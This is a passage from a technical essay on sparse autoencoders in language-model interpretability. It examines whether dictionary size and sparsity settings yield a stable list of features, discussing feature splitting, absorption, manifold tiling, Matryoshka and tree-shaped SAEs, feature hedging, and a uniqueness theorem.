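Language model activations are much further from such a stopping point. By Dorrell's figures for the GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents, λ is about 3% of a token's distance from the average activation. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual is about 37% of that distance, or roughly 12 times λ. By the residual test, more latents would still lower the loss.

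### A feature count that levels off

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report a small experiment in which the number of features did level off. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. In each task, the network has to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits is odd or even. The tasks limit how many meaningful features such a network can have. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the number of neurons, and varied the L1 penalty weight from 0.01 to 10.

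Bereska and colleagues found that the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty weight was 0.1 or more. At a weight of 0.01, the count kept growing at every dictionary size they tried, which they attribute to the SAE dividing single features into spurious parts. A weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

They did not count latents directly. Their measure, the number of "effective features", is

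$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is latent *i*'s share of the total activation. Four equally active latents give *F* = 4. If one of them splits into two equal halves, *F* rises to about 4.76, and if the new latent takes only a small share of the activation, *F* hardly changes. The difference can be large in practice. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents activate but the effective count is 5,600. A plateau in *F* is therefore compatible with some growth in the number of rarely active latents.

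The sparsity penalty probably has two effects, which would reconcile this result with the finding that a stronger penalty causes more absorption. When the penalty is weak, extra active latents add almost nothing to the loss, so the SAE can spread one feature over several latents or use latents for tiny residuals. A stronger penalty discourages this, but it also increases how much the SAE can lower its loss by merging the features that remain.

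The parity experiment doesn't settle the matter for language models. Text contains a long tail of rare concepts, and Templeton and colleagues were still finding latents for rarer ones in a dictionary of 34 million, so continued growth could come from real features as well as from splitting. There is also no known limit on the number of features against which to check a plateau. A researcher who raised the penalty until the count levelled off might have found the right list or suppressed part of it. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare networks under identical settings, because the absolute count depends on the SAE. The parity tasks also consist of binary bits, whereas some properties in text vary continuously.

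### Features that lie on a curve

A feature with a single direction can vary only in strength, and some properties seem to need more than that. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as the day of the week or a colour. They plotted the model's activations along the few directions in which they varied most. The days form a cycle, as earlier work had found. Colours lie on a curved surface, with hue going around it and lightness as another dimension. Such curves and surfaces are called feature manifolds.

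These shapes also matter for the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from the average position for one value to the average position for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The model can therefore use positions between the named values.

A circle shows why curves are a problem for counting latents. It lies in a plane, so four latents are enough to reconstruct it exactly: one for each direction along two axes. But most points on the circle then need two active latents. With more latents around the circle, each point is closer to one of them and needs less total activation. If *n* latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and reconstruct it exactly, the average total activation is

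$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

| Latents | Average total activation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 1.006 |
| No limit | 1 |

Each additional latent lowers the penalty, but by less than the one before. Dorrell's theory implies the same, because every point on a circle is on its own ray from the centre. Tiling means dividing a curve among latents that each cover a short stretch of it.

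Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty on points from such a circle. The SAEs did tile the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. For spheres in more dimensions, the loss levelled off only with far more latents, at least 10,000 in some cases.

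### Latents that a curve takes from rarer features

Tiling would matter less if it used only spare latents. Michaud and colleagues are concerned that it could use latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. They treat SAE training as a problem of allocating a fixed number of latents among features. If feature *i* is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

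$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on feature *i* and *N* is the dictionary size. For a feature that is simply present or absent, one latent is enough and more do not help. If all features are like this, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the *N* most common features. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries add rarer concepts.

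The outcome can be very different if additional latents keep lowering the loss on common features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A large α means that frequencies fall quickly, and a small β means that tiling keeps paying off for a long time. If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

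$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large represents only about five times as many features. A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it received more latents, and all the other features were either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, so about 97% of its latents were used on the manifold.

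Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles, and they acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions. They also had to guess α and β. They found a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They take this to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, well above β. But in their model this exponent should equal −(1 + α), so the measurements seem to imply a negative α, which would be below β, the harmless case. They also point out that the frequencies of latents may not match those of features.

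Michaud and colleagues consider another result the strongest argument against the problem. A real feature probably varies in strength, so its activations would fill a thick ring instead of a thin circle. When they varied the activations' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. The SAEs had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis.

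Dorrell's theory doesn't predict this, because varying the distance adds no new rays. The encoder probably explains the difference. Suppose a latent fires when a data point's component along its direction exceeds 0.9. At distance 1 from the centre, it fires on points within about 26 degrees of its direction. At distance 2, it fires within about 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires. The latent therefore can't cover the same narrow slice of the ring at every distance, so tiling no longer works well. A TopK SAE might behave differently, because it keeps whichever latents fire most strongly on each point. Bhalla and colleagues found that the TopK SAEs they trained tend to divide the space around the days of the week by angle. Michaud and colleagues tested thick rings only with ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold.

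If real SAEs devoted huge numbers of latents to a few low-dimensional manifolds, many decoder directions would be nearly identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope SAEs and did not find it on a large scale. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. They examined these neighbours in one SAE with about 262,000 latents and found that all of them were dead, so the pairs were not covering a manifold.

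This is good evidence against extreme tiling but not against moderate tiling. On a circle, neighbouring latents reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only when there are about 26 of them. With a dozen, the similarity would be only 0.87, which would not stand out. A manifold with more dimensions could hold many more latents before neighbours became that similar.

### Curves in the SAEs of a language model

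Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent known manifolds. In the best case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold, and the same group is active at every point on it. At the other extreme, shattering, each latent covers its own region and hardly any fire together. Dilution falls between the two, with many partly redundant latents that overlap.

They first tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents were active per input. With fewer active latents, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

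Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens and 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. On average, reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents sufficient for capture. They conclude that these SAEs are in the diluted regime.

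So a manifold can have far more latents than dimensions. However, the study doesn't directly test whether splitting is endless, because it used only two dictionary sizes and did not report how the number of latents per manifold changed between them. A better test would follow one manifold, such as colour, across many dictionary sizes.

Tiling also makes the set of latents less unique, because rotating all the latents around a circle by the same small angle gives an equally good dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents. If so, the network could have a stable circle even though no particular set of latents on it is the right one.

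They therefore propose treating the whole manifold as the unit and looking for groups of latents that belong to it. Their method estimates whether each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after controlling for all other latents. Either pattern can indicate a shared manifold. In one SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. The number of groups might be more stable across dictionary sizes than the number of latents, but they did not test this. They describe the grouping as an unreliable workaround.

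Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce such curves just by being active together. They show a curved arrangement of dates using 12 latents and one of colours using eight, all of which they picked by inspection.

### Which structures have a stopping point?

Splitting has a natural stopping point for a property that occurs alone and varies only in strength, because all its values lie on one ray. It also has one for a property with a fixed set of values, even if those values are arranged in a circle. If the seven days of the week always produced the same seven activations, seven latents would be enough. In real text, the surrounding words shift these activations, making them less distinct.

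Real SAEs can also stop splitting before they have one latent per value. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained have some latents for the last digit of a year and others for its decade. Ten of each could cover a century with 20 latents instead of 100, though two would have to be active at once. A limited dictionary may favour this arrangement, but with unlimited latents the L1 penalty would favour a separate latent for each year.

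In the ideal case, splitting has no natural stopping point for properties whose direction varies continuously, such as hue. The number of latents then depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and what the encoder can compute, so it is not a count of anything in the network.

Splitting also has no stopping point when independent features combine. If a network has just two atomic features, "blue" and "square", and their strengths vary, each ratio of strengths gives a different direction in activation space. An ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty would keep adding latents for new ratios. Endless splitting is therefore not evidence that a network lacks atomic features.

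## Do nested dictionaries remove the need to choose a size?

A small dictionary lacks latents for narrow concepts, while the broad latents in a large one tend to fail to activate on some inputs they should cover, so no single size works well for both narrow and broad concepts. Researchers can train SAEs of several sizes and compare them, but this takes a lot of compute and produces several lists of latents instead of one. The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains dictionaries of several sizes nested inside one another. Bussmann and colleagues designed it to preserve broad latents as the dictionary grows.

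### Five reconstructions from one dictionary

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order, and the first *m* of them form a dictionary of their own, called a prefix. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents and five prefixes, consisting of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the activations of all 65,536 latents for a batch of 2,048 activation vectors.
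2. A batch TopK rule sets all but the largest activations to zero. For an average L0 of 40, it keeps 81,920 of them.
3. The decoder reconstructs each vector five times, once from each prefix.
4. The loss adds up the five squared errors.

If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

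where the last term is a standard addition that revives dead latents. A latent among the first 2,048 affects all five errors, whereas one after position 30,720 affects only the last. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that the latents active on one token don't depend on what else is in the batch.

Training can also draw new prefix lengths at random for each batch, from a distribution that favours short ones. Bussmann and colleagues hoped this might give a smoother progression from general to specific, but in SAEs with about 16,000 latents it scored about the same as fixed lengths or slightly worse. They used fixed lengths for their main experiment.

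To see why nesting discourages absorption, suppose that "female" and "Lily" are features of strength 1 at right angles, and that the inner dictionary has a latent for "female" but none for "Lily". On an input with both features, if the outer dictionary's "Lily" latent absorbed "female", no inner latent would fire and the inner squared error would be 2. If the "female" latent fires, that error is only 1. With an L1 penalty of weight 0.1 at both sizes, absorption would lower the penalty by about 0.16 but raise the inner error by 1, so it would increase the total loss.

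### A toy tree, children's stories and Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial 20-dimensional data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could occur only when its parent did. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the child latents absorbed the parent features. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered the features almost exactly, and its parent latents kept firing when a child feature was present.

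The toy test relied on two numbers that nobody knows for a language model. Both SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity penalty adjusted itself during training to reach the true average number of active features, about 1.23. Bussmann and colleagues describe the self-adjusting penalty only for the Matryoshka SAE, so it may account for part of the difference between the two SAEs' results.

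The second test used a four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Bussmann and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on this model with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents and compared related latents across sizes. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", which now have their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also has separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its broader latents for female words and female names still fire on both. This example covers only one family of latents, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

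The largest test was on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other types, all with 65,536 latents, at average L0s from 20 to 320. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with the ordinary batch TopK SAE was:

| | Batch TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

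Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than ordinary SAEs, and the gap is even smaller when measured by the effect on the language model's predictions. At higher L0s, replacing Gemma's activations with the Matryoshka reconstruction harmed its predictions about as little as using the ordinary one. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

Three other tests checked whether latents isolate useful concepts. In sparse probing, a classifier identifies a property, such as a profession or a programming language, from one well-chosen latent. Across 35 such tasks, Matryoshka SAEs beat batch TopK SAEs at every sparsity and beat all other types at low L0. The second test trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all nurses are women, then removes the latents that carry the bias to see if the classifier gets better at recognising nurses. The third removes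 the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs did best of the seven types on both removal tests.

Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging results over three sparsity levels. As the dictionary grew, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other types often got worse. So researchers using Matryoshka SAEs have less reason to fear that a larger dictionary will degrade the broad latents.

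The advantage disappeared in a test on a model trained only to play chess, where researchers can check latents against known properties of the board. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these properties about as well as other SAEs did, and slightly worse when L0 was above 150. Bussmann and colleagues give this result little weight because the model is small, with only 512 dimensions. Nesting may also have helped little because facts about single squares don't form much of a hierarchy.

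### Where the boundaries fall

One Matryoshka SAE can replace a series of ordinary ones, because a researcher can cut it off after any prefix. Bussmann and colleagues compared the five prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE with five separate batch TopK SAEs of the same sizes and sparsity. The separate SAEs explained more variance, but the gap in the language model's performance narrowed as more of the Matryoshka prefixes were included. The innermost dictionary of this Matryoshka SAE, its first 2,304 of 36,864 latents, provided 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token.

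With nested dictionaries, researchers don't have to choose between one broad dictionary and one narrow one, but the prefix lengths are still arbitrary. Two latents in the same group, between the same two prefix boundaries, contribute to the same reconstructions, so they could swap places without changing the loss. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that training with just a few group sizes therefore breaks the symmetry between latents only partially.

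The same symmetry limits the protection against absorption. The "Lily" example works because the parent's latent and the child's are in different groups. If both were in one group, every reconstruction would include both or neither, and absorption would have the same advantage as in an ordinary SAE. More than half of the latents in the main Gemma experiment are in the last group, so a moderately rare category and its even rarer members could easily end up there together.

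First letters are probably a favourable case for nested dictionaries, since there are only 26 of them and they are very common. Their latents are likely to be in the first group, far from the latents for single words. The absorption rate of 0.05 may therefore understate the problem for concepts of intermediate breadth. A fairer test would measure absorption separately for parent latents in each group.

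Changing the boundaries affects benchmark scores. Bussmann and colleagues found that using three groups instead of five improved the language model's performance but increased absorption. Using ten groups reduced absorption slightly but lowered the language model's performance and the interpretability of the latents. The smallest dictionary also shrinks as the number of groups grows, from 8,192 latents with three groups to 2,048 with five and 384 with ten, so its size may matter more than the number of groups.

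None of this shows whether moving a boundary changes which concepts the SAE finds, since two dictionaries can have equal scores and different latents. The question seems to be open. One could test it by training several Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in their boundaries, matching their latents, and looking at concepts that lie near a boundary in one SAE and far from it in another. If the same concepts turned up regardless, this would be evidence that the hierarchy is more than a product of the training setup.

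The loss also imposes the order from general to specific. An early latent lowers all five errors, so training puts the latents that reduce the error most at the front. These often represent broad concepts, but a latent for a very common word can reduce the total error more than one for a broad category that rarely comes up. We can't conclude from the order of the latents that the network itself works from general to specific.

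The sparsity level must still be chosen too, and it can determine whether a narrow concept gets a latent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a parent direction with several children, each of which adds its own component of length α. It assumes that the innermost dictionary has a latent exactly along the parent direction. Firing a separate latent for a child then adds a fixed penalty λ and removes an error of α², so it lowers the loss only if λ is below α². For α = 0.3, a separate latent lowers the loss at a penalty of 0.05 but not at 0.1, so the depth of the hierarchy depends on the penalty even in this idealised case.

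### The errors of narrow dictionaries

The assumption that an inner latent lies exactly along the parent direction is doubtful. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features, an effect the paper calls feature hedging.

The inner dictionary in the earlier example has one latent for "female" and none for "Lily". If a text contains 100 female words and 20 of them are "Lily", a latent that points exactly along "female" reconstructs the other 80 perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on each "Lily", for a total of 20. Tilting the latent so that its "Lily" component is 24% as large as its "female" component reduces the error on each "Lily" to 0.55 and raises the error on each other word from 0 to 0.05. The total falls to about 15.3, the lowest a single direction can achieve. Training for accurate reconstruction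 therefore favours the tilted latent, even though it reconstructs none of the words perfectly.

Chanin and colleagues found almost exactly this in a toy SAE with one latent and two features, a parent and a child. The child occurred in 20% of the cases where the parent did, and the latent's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the child component never makes the latent fire on more inputs.

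Hedging can occur without one feature implying the other. When the second feature was more common in the presence of the first (20% against 10%), the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent acquired a negative component along the second, and a stronger penalty made no difference. When the features were independent, the latent did not mix them, but the SAE's constant vector still picked up part of the feature that had no latent.

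Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and, unlike absorption, gets worse as dictionaries shrink. A researcher who makes the dictionary smaller to avoid absorption therefore gets more hedging.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the extended SAE and an unextended copy. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part, so they measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, this measure was much higher at 4,096 latents and below than in wider SAEs, but it never reached zero.

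In one case, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responds to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. These two latents are the kind of parent and child one would expect. However, the measure may also count other changes as hedging. If a new latent is broad, narrower latents that had absorbed its direction could lose that part too.

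### Balancing hedging against absorption

The inner prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so they should show hedging. The smallest prefix in the main Gemma experiment has 2,048 latents, well within the range where Chanin and colleagues measured the most hedging in separate SAEs. The larger prefixes can't easily correct this. Activations are never negative, so removing a stray "Lily" component from the "female" latent's contribution would require another latent that points the opposite way. *SAE++* (2026), a study of visual concepts in models that process images and text, similarly argues that an error in an early direction affects every later prefix, because they all reuse that direction.

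The larger prefixes have some useful influence on the early latents during training. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked it, so that each group learned without regard to the larger reconstructions, absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing, the removal of biases and the language model's performance got worse. Hedging would explain this pattern, because blocking the influence turns the innermost group into an ordinary narrow SAE.

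Chanin and colleagues propose to balance the two errors by giving each prefix its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \dots$$

where the dots stand for the usual sparsity and auxiliary terms. Setting every $\beta_m$ to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to 0 gives an ordinary one. The reason for expecting a balance is that hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder direction, whereas absorption adds a negative one.

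In a toy example with one parent feature and three child features, absorption and hedging cancelled almost perfectly when the inner dictionary had a weight of 0.25. The SAE absorbed the parent when the weight was 0 and hedged when only the inner loss trained the parent's latent.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They gave the outermost prefix a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards, using ten random seeds for each factor. A factor of about 0.75, which gives the innermost prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary one on sparse probing, feature splitting and removing single classes, and it still scored well on absorption. But higher factors worked better for removing biases. The two removal tests are supposed to measure the same thing, and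 Chanin and colleagues do not fully understand why the results differ.

Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried weighting each prefix by the number of latents it added, but concluded in favour of equal weights. The unequal weights gave better language model performance but more absorption and a worse score on removing biases. The two results do not necessarily conflict. If Bussmann and colleagues applied this rule to their usual five groups, each weight would be about half of the next, which is much steeper than a factor of 0.75. They also trained on less data than Chanin and colleagues.

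The balanced version is probably a better SAE, but it has more settings than the standard one. Chanin and colleagues also show that one weight per prefix cannot always balance every pair of features, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. The right weight depends on how often features occur together, which is known in a toy model. For a language model, the researcher has to pick weights by their benchmark scores.

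### Do the same latents come back?

A canonical list should not depend on the random starting point of training either. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that nesting keeps early latents general and useful but does not guarantee that the same latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels. They offer this as motivation for their method and did not measure how many latents two independently trained Matryoshka SAEs share.

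Their method is meant to find a core of latents that stay useful when training starts over. In each cycle, they train a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B and estimate how strongly each latent in the smallest reconstruction affects the model's next-token prediction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect. The next cycle keeps the encoder directions of these latents frozen and starts nearly everything else from random values. After seven cycles, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two.

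As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another SAE with 197 random encoder directions in place of the core. During training, this SAE almost stopped using the random latents, whereas the selected ones had remained active. So the selected directions are useful to a new SAE. SAEs trained with the selected core at several sparsity levels matched or outperformed standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, including absorption, but their automatic interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0s.

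Reading the 197 latents as the start of a canonical list would be a mistake, because each cycle copied their encoder directions from the one before, which greatly helped them recur. Independent runs might not find them. They also make up only 0.3% of a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. The copying fixes only their encoder directions, so the threshold at which each one fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction can still change.

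Recurrence also depended on sparsity. In shorter trials with four cycles, a substantial share of the selected latents survived at a target L0 of 160 or 320, but few survived at 20 to 80, even though the method copied them in the same way. The low absorption rate of 0.05 comes from a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 40, so the settings that best preserve broad latents on the absorption test may not be those at which latents recur most reliably.

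### Dictionaries shaped like trees

The order of latents in a Matryoshka SAE doesn't specify which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. Researchers have to work this out afterwards, usually by checking whether the broad latent fires whenever the narrow one does. *Tree SAE* shows that this check can match unrelated latents. One latent in its experiments responds to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". It also fires weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words wrongly counts as its child. Another latent, with no clear meaning, fires on 20% of all tokens and looks like the parent of most of the dictionary.

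The alternative is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE to each latent of a top-level SAE. The design draws on earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 sublatents, works in a space of 4 or 8 dimensions, and runs only when its parent latent is active. At most one of its sublatents contributes at a time. For example, one top-level latent for marriage has sublatents for engagement and divorce. To keep the top level meaningful, the loss includes a term for how well the top level reconstructs the input on its own, much like the inner loss of a Matryoshka SAE.

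On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE. It also showed less absorption, and absorption rose more slowly as width increased. It duplicated fewer latents across languages too. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. On a scale from 0 for identical sets to 16 for no overlap, English and French differed by 8.4, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. The gain in reconstruction is harder to interpret because each of the 32 active top-level latents can also activate a sublatent, so up to 64 latents may be active, compared with 32 in the ordinary SAE.

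In this design, the researcher sets the shape of the hierarchy before training. It always has two levels, and every broad concept gets the same number of parts, whether it is "dog" or "question word". The design in *Tree SAE* lets a child latent fire only when its parent does, but it is more flexible because training periodically moves dead latents to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,000 latents, the tree design matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and was slightly worse on composition.

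It did much better at finding pairs in which the parent's and child's directions were both close to the direction of a probe for the child's concept, partly because its loss rewards such pairs. But its rigid structure left it with many more dead latents than other SAEs. The researcher also still has to choose the number of levels and the size of each.

A tree-shaped SAE can only arrange its features as a tree, so a good score doesn't show that the network organises them that way. Bussmann and colleagues found that some latents in their TinyStories SAEs were close to several broader ones, and they kept only the strongest link in order to draw a tree. Peng and colleagues report that ordinary SAEs recover broad and narrow features together at large widths, so an explicit hierarchy may not be needed to find both.

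## Could the right size and sparsity recover the network's features after all?

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that the right size and sparsity could recover the network's features, in a theory published in October 2026. They argue that a dictionary merges features when it has too few latents, or when too few latents can be active at once, and that a larger dictionary with a suitable sparsity separates them again. If so, features would split as dictionaries grew, but the list of features would eventually become stable.

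### One assumption, one dictionary

The theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. It assumes a fixed list of *M* directions, called atoms, such that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most *K* of them, each multiplied by a positive strength. The atoms also have to be distinct enough that the strengths can be worked out from the vector. If *A* is the matrix with the atoms as its columns, there must be a constant γ above zero such that

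$$\|A\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|$$

for every **v** with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. Two descriptions with at most *K* atoms each differ in at most 2*K* entries, so under this condition different descriptions never give the same vector.

The assumption makes the list complete by definition. Peng and colleagues prove that it is also unique among efficient dictionaries. Suppose there are 1,000 atoms and at most 10 are active at once. Then no other dictionary of 1,000 latents can describe every vector exactly with 10 active latents, and no finite dictionary can do it with nine. A dictionary of 999 latents would need at least 20 active latents on some inputs.

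The nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes activates one latent where the six-latent dictionary activates two. This doesn't contradict the claim about nine latents, because the theorem requires every combination of *K* atoms to occur in the data, with strengths that vary so freely that no finite set of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For two atoms, these subspaces are lines through the origin.

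If "blue" and "square" are either present or absent, every blue square has the same activation vector. That vector lies on one line, so one latent can reproduce it exactly. If the two strengths vary freely, blue squares fill a flat region between the "blue" and "square" directions, which no finite number of lines can cover. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to yes-or-no attributes. The coloured shapes also break the condition because no shape is both red and blue.

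Strictly speaking, no finite collection of texts can meet the condition, because a dictionary with one latent per text can represent each text with a single active latent, as in Dorrell's result for unlimited width. The theorem applies to an idealised network whose feature strengths vary continuously. This idealisation is fairly reasonable, because the surrounding words do shift the activations for a given concept. But the strengths of different features must also vary separately, and nobody has measured how far they do so in a language model.

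### Dictionaries with too few latents

A real SAE probably has far fewer latents than the network has features, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. The second theorem covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, number the atoms from most to least common, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the *m*-th. Peng and colleagues prove that a good enough dictionary of *m* latents recovers every atom for which

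$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. "Recovers" means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. "Good enough" means that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

The proof compares the best dictionary with one that consists of the *m* most common atoms. The latter makes errors only when rarer atoms are active, so its error is at most roughly proportional to $T(m)$. The best dictionary's error can be no larger. If it misrepresented an atom much more common than all the omitted atoms together, it would make errors too often to stay within that bound.

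The theorem assumes that no atom always accompanies another, that strengths are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and that the SAE's limit on active latents equals *K*. It also compares only dictionaries that themselves satisfy the γ condition. A dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and their exact sum "blue square" violates this condition, because the three directions can cancel out. An ordinary SAE has no such restriction, so training could still produce this dictionary. The theorem also concerns only dictionaries smaller than the true number of atoms, which nobody knows, so it doesn't exclude further splitting beyond that number.

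How much the theorem guarantees depends on how quickly features become rare. If $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with α above 1, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, and the condition holds for about the first

$$m^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

atoms, up to a constant. With α = 2 and 131,072 latents, this is the square root of 131,072, or about 360 atoms. Doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as large. With α = 1.2, the same dictionary is guaranteed only about seven atoms. With α at or below 1, there is no such guarantee, and the exponents that Michaud and colleagues estimated from the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs were both below 1.

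Even these figures ignore the constant *C*, which the formulas in the proof make larger than $10^{180}$ for *K* = 8. Taken literally, the bound therefore guarantees nothing for an undersized dictionary that anyone could train. A sharper proof might lower *C* a great deal. Peng and colleagues call the guarantees fairly weak and suspect the bound is far from tight. The logic is probably sound. They used AI to prove the general versions of the theorems, reviewed the proofs, and provided versions that a computer has checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

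In their simulations, they generated 512-dimensional vectors by combining 4,096 known atoms, eight at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. In one setting, with eight active latents, about 94% to 96% of the latents at each size had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every larger dictionary.

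Other synthetic data have given much worse results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features in a synthetic test, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. So training may not find the true features even when they exist. The theorem applies only to a dictionary whose error is close to the lowest possible, and it doesn't provide a way to train one.

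*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, instead proves that a particular training procedure recovers all the features when the data come from the paper's statistical model. The procedure keeps adjusting each latent's bias, which determines how easily the latent fires, so that it fires sometimes but not too often. This guarantee, too, applies to real activations only to the extent that they fit the model.

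### Pets, cats and dogs

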